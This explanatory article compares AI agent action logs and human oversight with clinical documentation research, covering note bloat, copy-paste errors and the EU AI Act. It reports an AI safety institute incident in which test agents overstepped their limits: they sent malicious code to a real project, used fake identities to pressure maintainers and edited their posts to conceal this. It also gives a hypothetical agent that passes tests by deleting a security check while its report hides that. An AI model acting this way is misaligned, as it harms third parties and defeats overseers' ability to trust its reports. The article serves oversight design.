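# AI agent action logs and human oversight: lessons from electronic health records

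## What agent logs, clinical records and oversight are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. The software that runs the agent records its actions in a log, which organisations often present as evidence that people oversee the agent. But a detailed log may show only that a record was kept, without helping anyone catch the agent's mistakes. Hospitals have faced a similar problem since they moved patient records onto computers. Clinicians write long notes, dismiss most of the software's warnings, and have little time to read their colleagues' notes.

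### One run and its three records

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an ordinary run in its developer documentation. A developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens auth.ts and the file that holds the tests, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass. It then tells the developer, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The agent works through tool calls, which are requests to open a file, run a command or the like that the surrounding software carries out. This run takes five tool calls, and a bigger job can take dozens in sequence.

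*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that such a session can leave. The stated plan is what the agent announces it will do, either in prose or as a task list. Anthropic's short example has no stated plan, but Claude Code has a plan mode, described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The action log records the agent's tool calls and their results. For the auth.ts run, it contains the first list of failures, the text of both files, the exact edit and the second test result. The self-report is the agent's written account of what it did, usually its final message to the user. In this run, it is the one closing sentence.

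The agent writes the plan and the self-report, while the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, writes the action log by recording each call as it happens. Because the agent does not control how the log describes its actions, the log is the only one of the three records that a reader can use to check the other two. This check is useful because self-reports mention only a small part of what agents do.

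Now suppose the agent got the tests to pass by deleting the line that rejects expired logins, and no test covers expired logins. The closing message could be exactly the same, and its claim about the tests would be true, but only the log would contain the deleted line.

The wider term "trace" covers everything that the software shows or stores about a run: the plan, running commentary, action log, screenshots and self-report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the information that a system gives its user about the agent's progress. Here it also includes stored information, because a later investigator will depend on it. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine, so the agent's prose and the harness's entries are in the same file and a reader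 has to tell them apart.

### The clinical counterparts

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software clinicians use to write notes, place orders and receive alerts about patients. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where staff also use it to look through a patient's earlier data and to support billing.

A progress note is a clinician's account of how the patient is doing and what should happen next, so it serves as both a self-report and a plan. An order is an instruction to give a drug, run a test or otherwise act on the patient's behalf, and is the closest hospital equivalent of a tool call. An alert is a software warning about a possible danger. Alerts typically concern harmful drug combinations and incorrect doses, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government-funded patient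 safety site. An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert and go ahead with the order.

A permission prompt, which an agent's software shows a person before the agent takes an action, is somewhat like a drug alert. In its manual mode, Claude Code shows one before it edits files or runs shell commands. A drug alert appears because the software has matched an order to a known danger, whereas this kind of prompt appears for a whole class of actions, whether or not anything looks wrong.

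Finally, entries in clinical records are signed. The US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require every entry in a patient's record to be dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible, and require much the same for every order. A signature identifies who is responsible for the entry, but it doesn't show that the person read it carefully. The same is true when someone clicks "approve" on an AI agent's action.

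### Oversight and documentation

Oversight is a person's ability to notice a fault in the work, judge it and change the outcome in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, proposes a similar working definition. It describes oversight as a deliberate human activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely or less severe. By that standard, a record contributes to oversight only if it changes someone's behaviour.

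*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) breaks the ability down further into four conditions. The overseer must have an available action that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the risk is there and what would reduce it (epistemic access), be able to carry the action through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). A log can help only with epistemic access. For example, someone who receives a perfect log of a bank transfer after the money has gone can no longer prevent the transfer.

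Documentation means making and keeping a record. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) distinguish it from accountability, which they treat as a procedure in which an actor has to answer to a forum that can question, judge and demand correction. A log may serve as evidence in that procedure, but it cannot replace it. They also warn that because tools and traces are already the most visible parts of agent systems, adding more of them can look like progress on accountability even when nobody gains the authority to stop an action or repair its effects.

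Documentation is still useful, because without a record nobody can reconstruct an incident or settle a dispute about it. Reading a log afterwards can even count as oversight in the full sense if some decision is still open, either because the effect can be reversed (as with code that nobody has released yet) or because the reader uses what went wrong to prevent the next failure. Gaube and colleagues include the second case in what they call systemic oversight, in which people look at a system's behaviour over many tasks and then redesign or retrain it.

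European law also treats logging and human oversight separately. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. That duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category of system. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people assigned to oversee a system can monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. An organisation could comply with Article 12 and have nobody who can do any of these things.

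### What has to happen before a record corrects an error

Gaube and colleagues make the detection of errors depend on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. For an error that a person is to catch through a record, it helps to cut the path more finely, into five stages. Take the deleted line in auth.ts:

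- The error has to be captured in the record. The harness logs the edit, so this stage goes well.
- It has to be put in front of someone. If the developer's screen shows the closing message and folds the edits away, the deletion is stored but nobody meets it.
- That person has to read it. The edit may be on the screen while the developer scrolls past.
- The reader has to recognise it. A developer who reads the deletion may take it for tidying up.
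- Somebody has to act on it in time, which here means before the code goes live and lets in people whose logins have expired.

Each stage passes on only some of the errors that reach it, so the share that gets through every stage is the product of the shares each one passes on. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Share of arriving errors that pass (invented) | Errors left out of 1,000 |
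| --- | --- | --- |
| Captured in the record | 0.99 | 990 |
| Put in front of someone | 0.3 | 297 |
| Read | 0.4 | 119 |
| Recognised | 0.5 | 59 |
| Acted on in time | 0.8 | 48 |

The share of errors that get corrected is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 5%, which leaves about 95% uncorrected. No single stage looks alarming on its own. For example, people recognise half of the errors they read, and act in time on four out of five of those.

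Suppose the organisation responds by improving its logging until it captures every error. The first factor rises from 0.99 to 1, and the number of corrected errors per 1,000 rises from 47.5 to 48. Better capture can't add more than this, because the log already captured 99% of errors. If the organisation instead doubles the share of logged material that people read, from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of corrected errors also doubles, to about 95 per 1,000. More logging can even reduce the number of errors corrected. If the extra detail puts readers off, so that they read 30% of what they are shown instead of 40%, then even with a complete log the number falls to 36 per 1,000.

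By the same calculation, even if people read everything put in front of them, only about 12% of errors would be corrected through the record. To correct half of all errors this way, with capture at 0.99, each of the four later stages would have to pass about 85% of what reaches it. If any stage passes nothing, for instance because the reviewer has no authority to stop a release, no errors are corrected through the record. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about the path of a single action from permission to repair, which in their account breaks at its weakest missing connection.

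The model counts only errors that people correct using the record, though a failed test or an angry customer may reveal others. The multiplication is valid only if each share is a share of the errors left after the previous stage. In practice, the shares also depend on one another, as the case of the discouraged readers shows, so improving one stage may make another worse.

The result on logging assumes that the log already captures nearly everything. That is a fair assumption for tool calls that pass through the harness, but not for actions taken through a channel that nobody has instrumented. If the log caught only half of the errors, better logging could double the yield. Capture also requires more than storing a record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered a record without establishing the legally relevant fact,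 such as whether the person who approved a payment had the right to do so.

### Why hospitals, and where the comparison fails

After a record is captured, oversight depends largely on what reaches the people reviewing it, whether they have time for it, whether they can recognize a fault, and whether they can still do something about it. Hospitals have dealt with these problems on a large scale for years. In the United States, EHRs became core infrastructure after a 2009 federal law, and researchers have since had time to study how busy professionals handle long records, frequent warnings and compulsory signatures. They use the term "alert fatigue" for clinicians' tendency to stop responding to warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. The evidence on people who supervise agents is much newer. The clinical evidence can therefore suggest where oversight through records is likely to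 fail, though three differences between the two settings limit what it can prove.

Clinicians write notes partly for payment and legal defence. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, list four aims of a patient's chart note: to remind its author, to inform colleagues, to meet medicolegal and billing requirements, and to educate the patient. One surgeon told Lee and colleagues: "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" German interviewees in *Psychiatrists’ perceptions of conditions and consequences* also named legal documentation and proof of service among the functions of their notes. These requirements account for some of the growth of clinical notes. Agent logs are not subject to them, so figures on the length of clinical notes do not carry over to logs. This difference may shrink once regulators require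 logs and companies expect to defend themselves with them, because the logs will then have readers other than the person trying to catch a mistake.

The second limit is that the harness captures action logs automatically. A clinician can forget to write something down, or copy yesterday's text although the patient has changed. An action log does not depend on the agent's memory or honesty in this way, so clinical findings about inaccurate notes apply far more to the agent's self-report than to the log. The drawback is that nobody has selected what matters in a raw log, as the author of a good note does. The log also grows with every step the agent takes, since nobody has to spend time writing it.

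Finally, software can read agent logs cheaply. EHR alerts already use software to check what a professional is about to do, but they look for particular dangers in an order. A language model can read an agent's entire run, including every command and its result, even when the log is longer than any human reviewer would tolerate. Claude Code already has a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Such monitors could raise the share of errors that reach a person (0.3 in the invented example) well beyond what a hospital could achieve by asking its doctors to read more. They will also miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and the person who receives their warnings is in much the same position as a doctor looking at an alert.

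## Deciding what to record and for whom

Anyone setting up oversight of an agent has to choose what the surrounding software records. Recording everything is the easy choice, because recording costs almost nothing and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Hospitals gradually came to do something similar with clinical notes, and researchers have measured the results.

### How a record grows without a named reader

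A billing office, a lawyer, or a manager who wants a statistic may ask for an extra line in a clinical note. Adding it takes the author a few seconds, or no time if the software inserts it, but every later reader has to read or skip it. If the note is for a named reader with a particular decision to make, the author has a reason to refuse the line when that reader can decide without it. Otherwise, the only test is whether somebody might want the line some day, and almost any line passes. Removing a line is also harder than adding one, because whoever removes it gets the blame if someone later looks for it.

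*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured this growth at Oregon Health & Science University, an academic medical centre. The study covered 2.7 million outpatient progress notes written by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties between 2009 and 2018. Median note length grew by 60%, from 401 to 642 words.

They also measured redundancy, the share of a note's words that appear in exactly the same order in the same author's last note about the same patient. Among the about one million notes that had a suitable earlier note for comparison, median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

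Applying those shares to the median lengths gives a rough idea of where the growth came from. In 2009 about 192 of the 401 words were repeats and 209 were new. In 2018 about 377 of the 642 were repeats and 265 were new. So readers got some 56 more words of new text per note, and 185 more words that the previous note already contained. (This is only approximate, because medians don't multiply exactly and the two measures cover different sets of notes.)

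For 2017 and 2018, the EHR had also recorded how each piece of text entered a note. In 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the average note. Another 14.7% was copied, and 55.9% came from templates, which are preset forms that the software fills with standard phrases or data from elsewhere in the record. Templates supplied nearly four times as much text as copying did, though complaints about note bloat often focus on copying.

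The study covered one institution and one EHR, and did not link note length to patient outcomes. Some repetition is also harmless or even necessary. For example, a penicillin allergy recorded in March may well need to be in the June note too, because the patient is still allergic.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined whole records instead of pairs of notes. It covered all the notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020, which came to 104 million notes and 33 billion words on almost two million people. It counted a word as duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in that patient's record, whoever wrote it. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate. The method finds only exact repetition,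 so the true share is probably higher.

The duplicate share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the data began in January 2015 and notes from that year had few earlier notes to match.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the duplication to how EHRs organise text. The software requires a new document for every patient encounter and a separate one for every author. A fact that stays true for years, such as a chronic illness and the reason for its treatment, therefore sits in an old note that few people will open. The practical way to keep it visible is to copy it into today's note. The sources of the duplicate text fit this account, with 54.1% coming from the same author's earlier writing and 45.9% from other authors.

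If a hospital banned copying, the facts would stay spread across old notes. Steinkamp and colleagues call this scatter, and measure it by how many notes someone must open to find 500 words of new text. Telephone call notes contain little duplication but average only 42 new words each, so a reader needs about a dozen of them to reach 500. Daily progress notes keep most of the relevant information in one place but contain a lot of repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues propose a shared document that staff edit in place, with a version history that preserves earlier text.

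An agent's action log is structured like those records, with a separate entry for each step. If the agent opens auth.ts ten times, the log may contain ten copies of the file, and a reader who wants to know how the file changed has to piece the edits together. For code, at least, version control software already solves this problem by keeping one current copy of each file and a history of changes, so a reviewer can see what changed without reading the whole run.

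### Why clinicians kept adding text

Payment is the usual explanation. American insurers pay for an outpatient visit according to its level, with higher levels for more demanding visits. From 1995, the level depended on how many elements of the history and examination the doctor had documented (Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier, 2022, *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*), so documenting more elements could justify a higher fee.

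The Oregon data are consistent with this. Rule and colleagues found that notes for level 4 visits were 27.9% longer than notes for level 3 visits, after adjusting for the year, the author's experience and whether the patient was new. But sicker patients need both a higher level of care and a longer note, so the comparison can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of illness. Level 4 notes were also slightly less redundant than level 3 notes, which suggests that doctors didn't reach the higher level mainly by pasting in old text.

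Doctors also write longer notes to protect themselves legally. They learn the maxim "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done", so they record normal findings as well as abnormal ones. Each normal finding gives the author some legal protection but adds another line for the next doctor to read. Templates with every finding already marked normal make this quick, but can also produce a record of examinations that nobody performed.

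Software then made long notes easier to write. A doctor can import a medication list or a set of laboratory results with one click. In the Oregon notes, each extra percentage point of copied text was associated with a 1.5% longer note, and each extra point of templated text with a 1.6% longer one.

Habit and training seem to matter too, though nobody has a good explanation of how. Rule and colleagues unexpectedly found that trainee doctors wrote notes 26.3% longer than senior doctors did, and that clinicians who joined the institution later wrote longer notes than those who joined earlier. The gap between trainees and senior doctors can be much wider in a single setting. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, a study of hospital notes, the median note length was 10,690 characters for trainees and 1,922 for senior doctors.

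### Notes stayed long after the payment rule changed

On 1 January 2021 the US government removed much of the financial reason for long outpatient notes. Doctors no longer had to document set elements of the history and examination to justify a visit's billing level. They could choose the level based on the time they spent or the complexity of their medical decisions. If payment had been the main reason notes were long, notes should have become shorter.

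*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) reported no change, on average, in overall note length or in the amount of text from any source in the first months after the rule changed. The data covered more than 300,000 clinicians who use software from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, according to Apathy's article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Billing changed at once. Dermatologists went from billing 22% of their visits at level 4 to billing 34%. Clinicians clearly knew about the new rule and used the part that raised their income.

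Apathy suggested that writing habits might need more time to change. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023), which examined 1.7 billion notes for Epic's own research group, found that the average length rose 8.1%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. Time spent writing each note fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes over the same period.

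Without a comparison group, we can't know how long the notes would have become under the old rule. They grew by 8.1% in three years, or less than 3% a year, while the Oregon notes had grown by about 5% a year over the previous decade. The new rule may therefore have slowed the growth, but the comparison is rough because the first figure is a national average in characters and the Oregon figure is a median in words from a single centre.

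Data from a second vendor also suggest that the rule saved little time. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, followed 18,392 physicians in four specialties who used the Cerner EHR. By the end of 2021, documentation time per visit had fallen by between 6.6 and 16.2 seconds, depending on the specialty, and it had already been falling slightly before the change.

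Changes in note length varied considerably around the averages. About 40% of the clinicians in the Epic data shortened their notes, and organisations that reduced copying and automatic text insertion also reduced their average note length. The new payment rule made shorter notes possible but didn't produce them on its own, because the old templates were still in the software and somebody had to remove what the rule no longer required. An organisation that drops a reporting requirement for its agents should likewise expect the fields to stay in the log until somebody deletes them.

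Making notes easier to write has had mixed effects on their length. AI scribes draft notes by listening to the visit. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, 92 clinicians spent less time on each note after they began using one, but their average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes in an emergency department were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe. Whether notes get longer probably depends on what the designers tell the software to leave out.

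### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed, and on deployers, who use one in their work. The duties below apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
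| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use where necessary |

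As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

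Providers and deployers of all AI systems already have a weaker duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Data protection law also already applies to any personal data in a log.

Many agents will never fall under the high-risk rules. The rules would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not a coding agent that repairs a company's login page. They are still a useful guide for organisations with no legal duty to follow them, because they treat logging and oversight as separate tasks.

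The separation between logging and oversight is clearest in the deployer's duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. A deployer can't make up for neglecting one by doing more of the other. Suppose a company runs an agent that ranks job applicants. If it stores every log for six months but allows nobody on its staff to overrule a ranking, it meets paragraph 6 but breaches paragraph 2, which requires that overseers have authority. If it instead gives a trained recruiter full power to overrule the agent but deletes its logs every Friday, it breaches paragraph 6.

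The two jobs overlap in places. *Article 12* requires logging that helps identify risks, helps the provider monitor the system after sale, and helps the deployer monitor its operation. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provider's duty to keep logs, does not mention anyone reading them.

Article 12 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, and requires the log to identify the people who verified each match. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An investigator could at least use the log to find those people and ask what they checked. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require the log to show that a person reviewed anything.

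### Logs that nobody reads until something goes wrong

A log that nobody reads daily can still be worth keeping, because investigators often can't know which details they need until after an incident, when it is too late to record them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, benefited from its stored records in the summer of 2026.

AISI was testing how well several models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source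 project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI's records accumulated for about three days without preventing any of the agents' actions. AISI acknowledged that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. A human maintainer of the open-source project, who had no access to the records, refused the malicious code.

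The stored runs became valuable afterwards. AISI went through all 122 of them, using automated scanning and expert reading, and established several things that the original alert could not have told it:

- The extent of the problem. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.
- The order of events in the worst run. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Anyone who had only the public page to go on might have missed what the posts originally contained.
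- Connections between runs. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.
- A partial explanation. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too, so the faulty prompt could not be the whole cause.

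With these findings, AISI could notify the people affected and work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

In October, AISI (2026) published a further inquiry into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), shows what investigators could and couldn't learn from the stored records. The transcripts contained the model's written reasoning, in which it concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. To find out whether this belief explained the attacks, the researchers had to rebuild the situation in simulation and run the model again.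 The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The model's written reasoning, like a self-report, therefore deserved less trust than the log of its actions.

Stored transcripts also let outsiders check the work. Anthropic examined the nine Mythos 5 runs itself and published its findings in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's inquiry.

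In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search did not cover everything the company had stored. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum in the AI Act, would no longer have had the record.

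Hospitals have an equivalent in the activity data that EHRs collect in the background. Clinicians don't read these data while treating patients, but researchers have learned a lot from them. Maisel and colleagues calculated documentation time for 18,392 physicians from recorded keyboard, mouse and software actions, without anyone having to time them in person. Rule and colleagues could separate typed from templated text only because the software had tracked how the text was entered. Their data on this began in 2017, and the earlier years could not be recorded afterwards, so they could not tell whether templates had driven the growth since 2009.

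### The costs of keeping everything

Storage is the smaller concern, at least for text. If an agent's run produces 100 log entries of 10 kilobytes each, and an organisation makes 1,000 runs a day, the logs take up one gigabyte a day, or about 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Adding a 500-kilobyte screenshot to each entry would take about 18 terabytes more a year.

Searching logs takes more resources than storing them. After the missed incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Few organisations will have that many logs, or the means to review nine million of them with a language model.

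Privacy is the more serious objection to keeping everything. An action log contains whatever the agent opened, which may include customers' addresses, employees' emails or a password in a configuration file. Copying all of this into one place creates a new target for thieves. And if an agent read a customer's account and the harness logged the result, the company may still have her details after deleting the account at her request.

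European law leaves this conflict partly open. The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A stated purpose such as "to reconstruct security incidents, for twelve months, with access only for the incident team" is much better than "it might be useful one day."

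Logs also record what the people working with the agent do. The data that let Maisel and colleagues measure time spent on documentation could also let a manager rank doctors by typing speed. A log that shows how long each reviewer looked at an edit before approving it would help test whether oversight works, but reviewers may reasonably want to know who else will see the log.

An organisation can reduce these drawbacks and still be able to investigate. The harness can remove passwords before it writes an entry. The organisation can also keep a brief record of each action (which tool the agent called, when, and on which file) for a long time and the full contents for a shorter period. Once the full contents are deleted, some questions can't be answered. The brief record of the auth.ts run would show that the agent edited the file, but not that it deleted the line rejecting expired logins.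 For code, the version history would still show the deletion. There may be no second copy of an email or a payment, which is a reason to keep the full contents of those actions for longer.

### Giving each record a reader, a decision and a deadline

The growth of clinical notes is a reason to start with the decisions people have to make, and then work out which records they need. A team that starts with the available records will find a possible use for each of them. The procedure below is a suggestion, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

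1. List the decisions that a person could still change: whether to merge an edit, stop a run, send a payment or narrow the agent's permissions.
2. Name the person who makes each decision, and a deputy. Check that this person has the authority and the technical means to carry it out.
3. Set a deadline that falls before the effect becomes hard to reverse.
4. Choose the smallest record that lets the person decide, and work out whether they have time to read it.
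5. Go through the records left over. Label each one "kept for investigation only", or stop collecting it.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) gives similar advice about proving oversight to a regulator. Its *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* calls for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Companies tend to offer an organisational chart, which the IAPP says "is not an oversight control."

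For a company whose coding agent maintains a login service, the result might look like this. The deadlines and retention periods are invented.

| Record | Reader | Decision | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits to login code | A developer who did not set the task | Merge, change or reject | Before the code goes live |
| Agent's closing message | The developer who set the task | Accept the work or send it back | Before closing the task |
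| Alert about a connection to an unapproved address | Security engineer on call | Stop the run or let it continue | Within 15 minutes |
| Weekly count of rejected and reversed edits | Team lead | Widen or narrow the agent's permissions | Every Monday |
| Full action log | Kept for investigation only | None until an incident | Delete after 12 months |
| Screenshots of the terminal | None | None | Do not collect |

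An impressive plan is most likely to fail at the fourth step. If the agent makes 60 edits a day to the login code and each takes five minutes to review, the developer in the first row needs five hours a day to review them. The company then has to add reviewers, give the agent less work, or decide openly which edits will go live without review. If it does none of these, the table will still list a reviewer, but the edits will go through unread.

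Records kept for investigations also need some care, even though nobody reads them day to day. Someone has to be responsible for them and know every place they are stored, or a search will miss some, as Anthropic's search did. The company should decide which events open an investigation and who may then see the records. Every few months, the person responsible should pick an old run at random and try to reconstruct it from the log alone, while any gaps can still be fixed.

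## Checking that the record matches what was done

A complete record can still be false, and a false record can lead even a reader with enough time and authority to the wrong decision. A doctor can fill in every field of a note with yesterday's findings, or with an examination they never performed. Researchers have checked clinical notes against drug records, audio recordings and observers' checklists, and have begun to check agents' self-reports against their action logs.

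### Statements that have gone out of date

A statement that was true when written can be false by the time it is copied into a later note. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 daily progress notes from the medical intensive care unit of one academic hospital. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of text in trainee doctors' notes that was copied rose from 42% to 56%, while the share that trainees typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%.

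One reviewer checked the copied text in 173 trainee notes from 2022 against drug records, scan reports, orders and specialists' recommendations. The rest of each note was masked. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes, or about three per note across the whole sample.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 320 | The plan left out an antibiotic that doctors had ordered |
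| Wrong statement | 143 | The note had a psychiatric drug on hold, but the patient was still receiving it |
| Out-of-date statement | 58 | The note had doctors stopping a heart drug that they had since restarted |

These figures don't show that copying caused the errors. The reviewer checked only copied text, so we don't know how often typed text was wrong. A tired trainee typing a plan from memory could also leave out an antibiotic. If copying were the main cause, notes with a larger share of copied text should have had more errors of every kind. Only out-of-date statements were more common in those notes, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The error categories also overlap. The reviewer classed "No new imaging" as wrong rather than out of date, though the author had copied it from a two-day-old note and the patient had since had two scans.

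The study covered one unit in one hospital, had no second reviewer to check the first, and did not examine whether any of the errors affected a patient. A systematic review summarised by AHRQ PSNet concluded that copying was common and that evidence of it harming patient safety was limited. *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs*, a bulletin from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, does describe several cases of harm, including a death.

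### Examinations that nobody performed

Unlike out-of-date statements, which were once true, some entries describe things that never happened, and finding these requires someone to observe the work. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits at two hospitals. Audio recorders captured the conversations, and the observers ticked off each part of the physical examination as the doctor performed it. The researchers told the doctors that this was a time-and-motion study so that they would write their notes as usual.

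American doctors record symptoms and examinations by body system, such as the heart or the digestive tract. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems that doctors had documented asking about (755 of 1,961). Observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations that could be verified by watching (760 of 1,429).

The first figure is low largely because of one stock phrase. In more than half of the notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%.

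The unsupported entries were mostly for the parts of the examination least relevant to the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. This can mislead a doctor who later sees the same patient about an earache, because the old note records a normal ear examination that probably never took place, and nothing in the note distinguishes it from the real abdominal examination.

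The study included only nine trainees from one programme, and most of the observers were undergraduates who may have missed subtle manoeuvres. Three other doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. However, the researchers resolved ambiguous cases in the doctors' favour. The visits took place between 2016 and 2018, when payment rules still rewarded doctors for documenting more body systems.

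### Notes that software drafts

An AI scribe's notes can contain errors even though it listens to the visit. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. They found that 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that still counted as an error after a strict check.

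Two of the products recorded telephone calls as physical examinations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it. In a third case, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

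The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. AI models did most of the judging, and they were told to reject any suspected error if they could defend doing so. Fox and colleagues then had one of the same models recheck a sample of 115 notes, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of those notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians checked small samples of the errors that had passed the strict test. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the strict count misses many errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any suspected error a study shows them. A company that wants an error rate for its agents' self-reports will face the same problem, and should write down what counts as an error before it starts counting.

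Doctors who reviewed draft notes on their own visits found fewer faults. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and, in 5.3%, an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. If the last rate held for all 7,545 drafts in the pilot, about 400 contained such an error.

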